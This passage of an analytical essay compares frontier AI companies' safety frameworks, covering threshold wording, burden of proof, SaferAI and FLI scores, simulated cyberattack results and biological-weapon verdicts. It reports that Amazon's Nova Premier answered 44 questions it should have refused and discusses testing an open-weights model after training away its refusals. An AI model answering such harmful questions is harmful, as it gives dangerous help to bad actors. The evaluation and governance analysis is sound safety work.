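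Amazon and Anthropic both had uncertain evidence about biological weapons that spring, but their rules treated it differently. Anthropic had to show that a model was below the threshold, so doubt was a reason to add protection. Amazon's duties begin only once a model has crossed its threshold, so the company had no duty to act on the Nemesys finding, even though it suggested danger.

Nova Premier solved one hacking challenge in forty and produced no good solution to the research tasks that METR checked. It was probably much weaker than Anthropic's model, so it would be unfair to fault Amazon for not doing what Anthropic did. But the two cases show that a framework can borrow the word "threshold" without a rule about who has to prove what. Amazon's framework lacks such a rule, whereas Anthropic's rule allowed its policy to affect a real model before anyone had proof of danger.

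### SaferAI's scores

In a 2025 study for SaferAI, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. Amazon, Microsoft and xAI scored in between, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 51 percent.

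The possible gain from copying varies a great deal by subject.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

A later company could improve its governance a lot by copying, for example by appointing a risk officer or bringing in internal auditors. It has much less to copy in risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and turning that into thresholds. Later companies borrowed the vocabulary of thresholds from this area, where the leading companies were weakest. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining the risk it would accept.

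Stelling and colleagues caution that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company's practice can exceed its framework or fall short of it. Amazon strengthened its radiological filters even though its framework did not require it. Microsoft carefully defined four grades, but the two model cards don't use them.

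The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 assessment, which looked beyond the documents, ranked the leading companies similarly to assessments of the documents alone. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations, so the company with the highest-scoring framework was not the strongest at testing its models.

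### One word, several triggers

The leading companies set different thresholds for danger, so a company that copied one exactly would still not have adopted an industry standard. Anterola and colleagues compared the leading companies' thresholds in July 2026 and found the widest gap in cybersecurity, where OpenAI had two levels (High and Critical), Google DeepMind had one, and Anthropic had none. OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's level describe roughly the same harm, but OpenAI considers what the model can do, while Google DeepMind considers how much harm would probably follow. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's.

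Two models from April 2026 were tested on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, added safeguards and started a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview was better at the attack, but Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold for it to cross. Anthropic could still choose to protect the model, but outsiders could not point to a rule in the policy that required it to.

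Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard under which a company must strengthen its safeguards if a model completes the whole simulated attack even once within a fixed limit on computing. Both models would have met that condition. Other companies could run the same test, and an outside auditor could repeat it. However, success in a simulation is only indirect evidence of what criminals could do against a real company.

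To explain why the floor matters, they estimate the harm from each kind of attack:

Expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, add up the differences, and adjust the total for how widely the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's own service counts as 1. Limiting access to trusted customers lowers the figure, while publishing the weights can raise it above 1.

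For a model with public access, the researchers' central estimate is $67.9 billion of additional harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, a company would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level (1 ÷ 67.9). Neither figure is a forecast, because the researchers chose many of the inputs themselves, and their estimate of existing cybercrime, $500 billion a year, could be five times too high or two times too low. They also left out the help that AI gives defenders. The calculation does show that a threshold based on ability and one based on harm can give different results for the same model, depending on who can use it. The choice of threshold matters more for an open-weights model such as Ergo than it did for the Nova models.

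On biological weapons, the leading companies' lower thresholds look more alike, but the companies have reached different verdicts.

| Company | Name of the lower threshold | Model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production (CB-1) | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Provisionally crossed, as a precaution |
| OpenAI | High | GPT-5, 2025 | Treated as High without definitive evidence |
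| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Not reached |

The verdicts could all be correct, because the models differ. But Google DeepMind's level also requires additional expected harm at severe scale, so a model could help novices as much as Claude Opus 4 did without reaching that level.

Anthropic has had trouble applying its own wording. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passes the lower threshold. It also conceded that on a literal reading of the higher threshold, "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons. Anthropic thought this reading missed the risk it cared about and rewrote the threshold the next month. A company that had copied the earlier sentence would have been left with wording that Anthropic no longer took literally.

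Anterola and colleagues had too little evidence to derive a numerical floor for biological weapons. Most tests cover planning and laboratory knowledge, and no agreed test measures how much a model helps someone prepare an agent for use or release it. Amazon's threshold requires a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, so its evaluators face the same problem.

### Borrowed vocabulary or untested duties

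On one reading of this evidence, the later companies took mainly vocabulary. Amazon has "critical" thresholds but has not published a result that would count as crossing one. Microsoft has four grades but left them out of two model cards, and xAI has risk tiers that it has not publicly defined. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards when evidence was uncertain, whereas Amazon's framework required no action when Nemesys found a worrying ability in Nova Premier.

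On the opposite reading, the companies took on real duties that no model has yet tested. Most of these duties are conditional. A sincere company with a model as weak at hacking as Nova Premier would also have found it below the cyber threshold and released it, so the verdicts can't show how Amazon would treat a dangerous model. Amazon also did things that a company interested only in vocabulary would probably have avoided. It paid for a large study, let METR examine transcripts, and published the finding that its model had answered 44 questions it should have refused.

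The evidence suggests that Amazon's duty to test has governed real models, but that its duty to withhold a model has not. The testing had flaws, which Amazon partly corrected between the two evaluations. Without a stated standard for crossing a threshold, Amazon could put off withholding a model for a long time. The case for Microsoft is weaker because, although it clearly tests its models, the two cards don't show that its borrowed grades affected a decision. xAI's 2025 limits were specific enough to govern a release, but they had little to do with dangerous abilities, and the company has since dropped them.

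California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anterola and colleagues point out that there is no penalty for missing a standard shared across companies. A company with exact thresholds therefore takes on more legal risk than one with vague thresholds, which gives later companies a reason to borrow the leading companies' wording but leave the thresholds undefined.

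Ergo and MAI Cyber 2 Flash are better tests of whether the borrowed rules govern real models than any of the earlier models. For Ergo, useful evidence would be an assessment by outside testers who had first tried to train away its refusals, along with a statement of what result would have stopped the release. For MAI Cyber 2 Flash, useful evidence would be its grades on Microsoft's own scale before and after safeguards, because a high grade after safeguards would require Microsoft to hold the model back.
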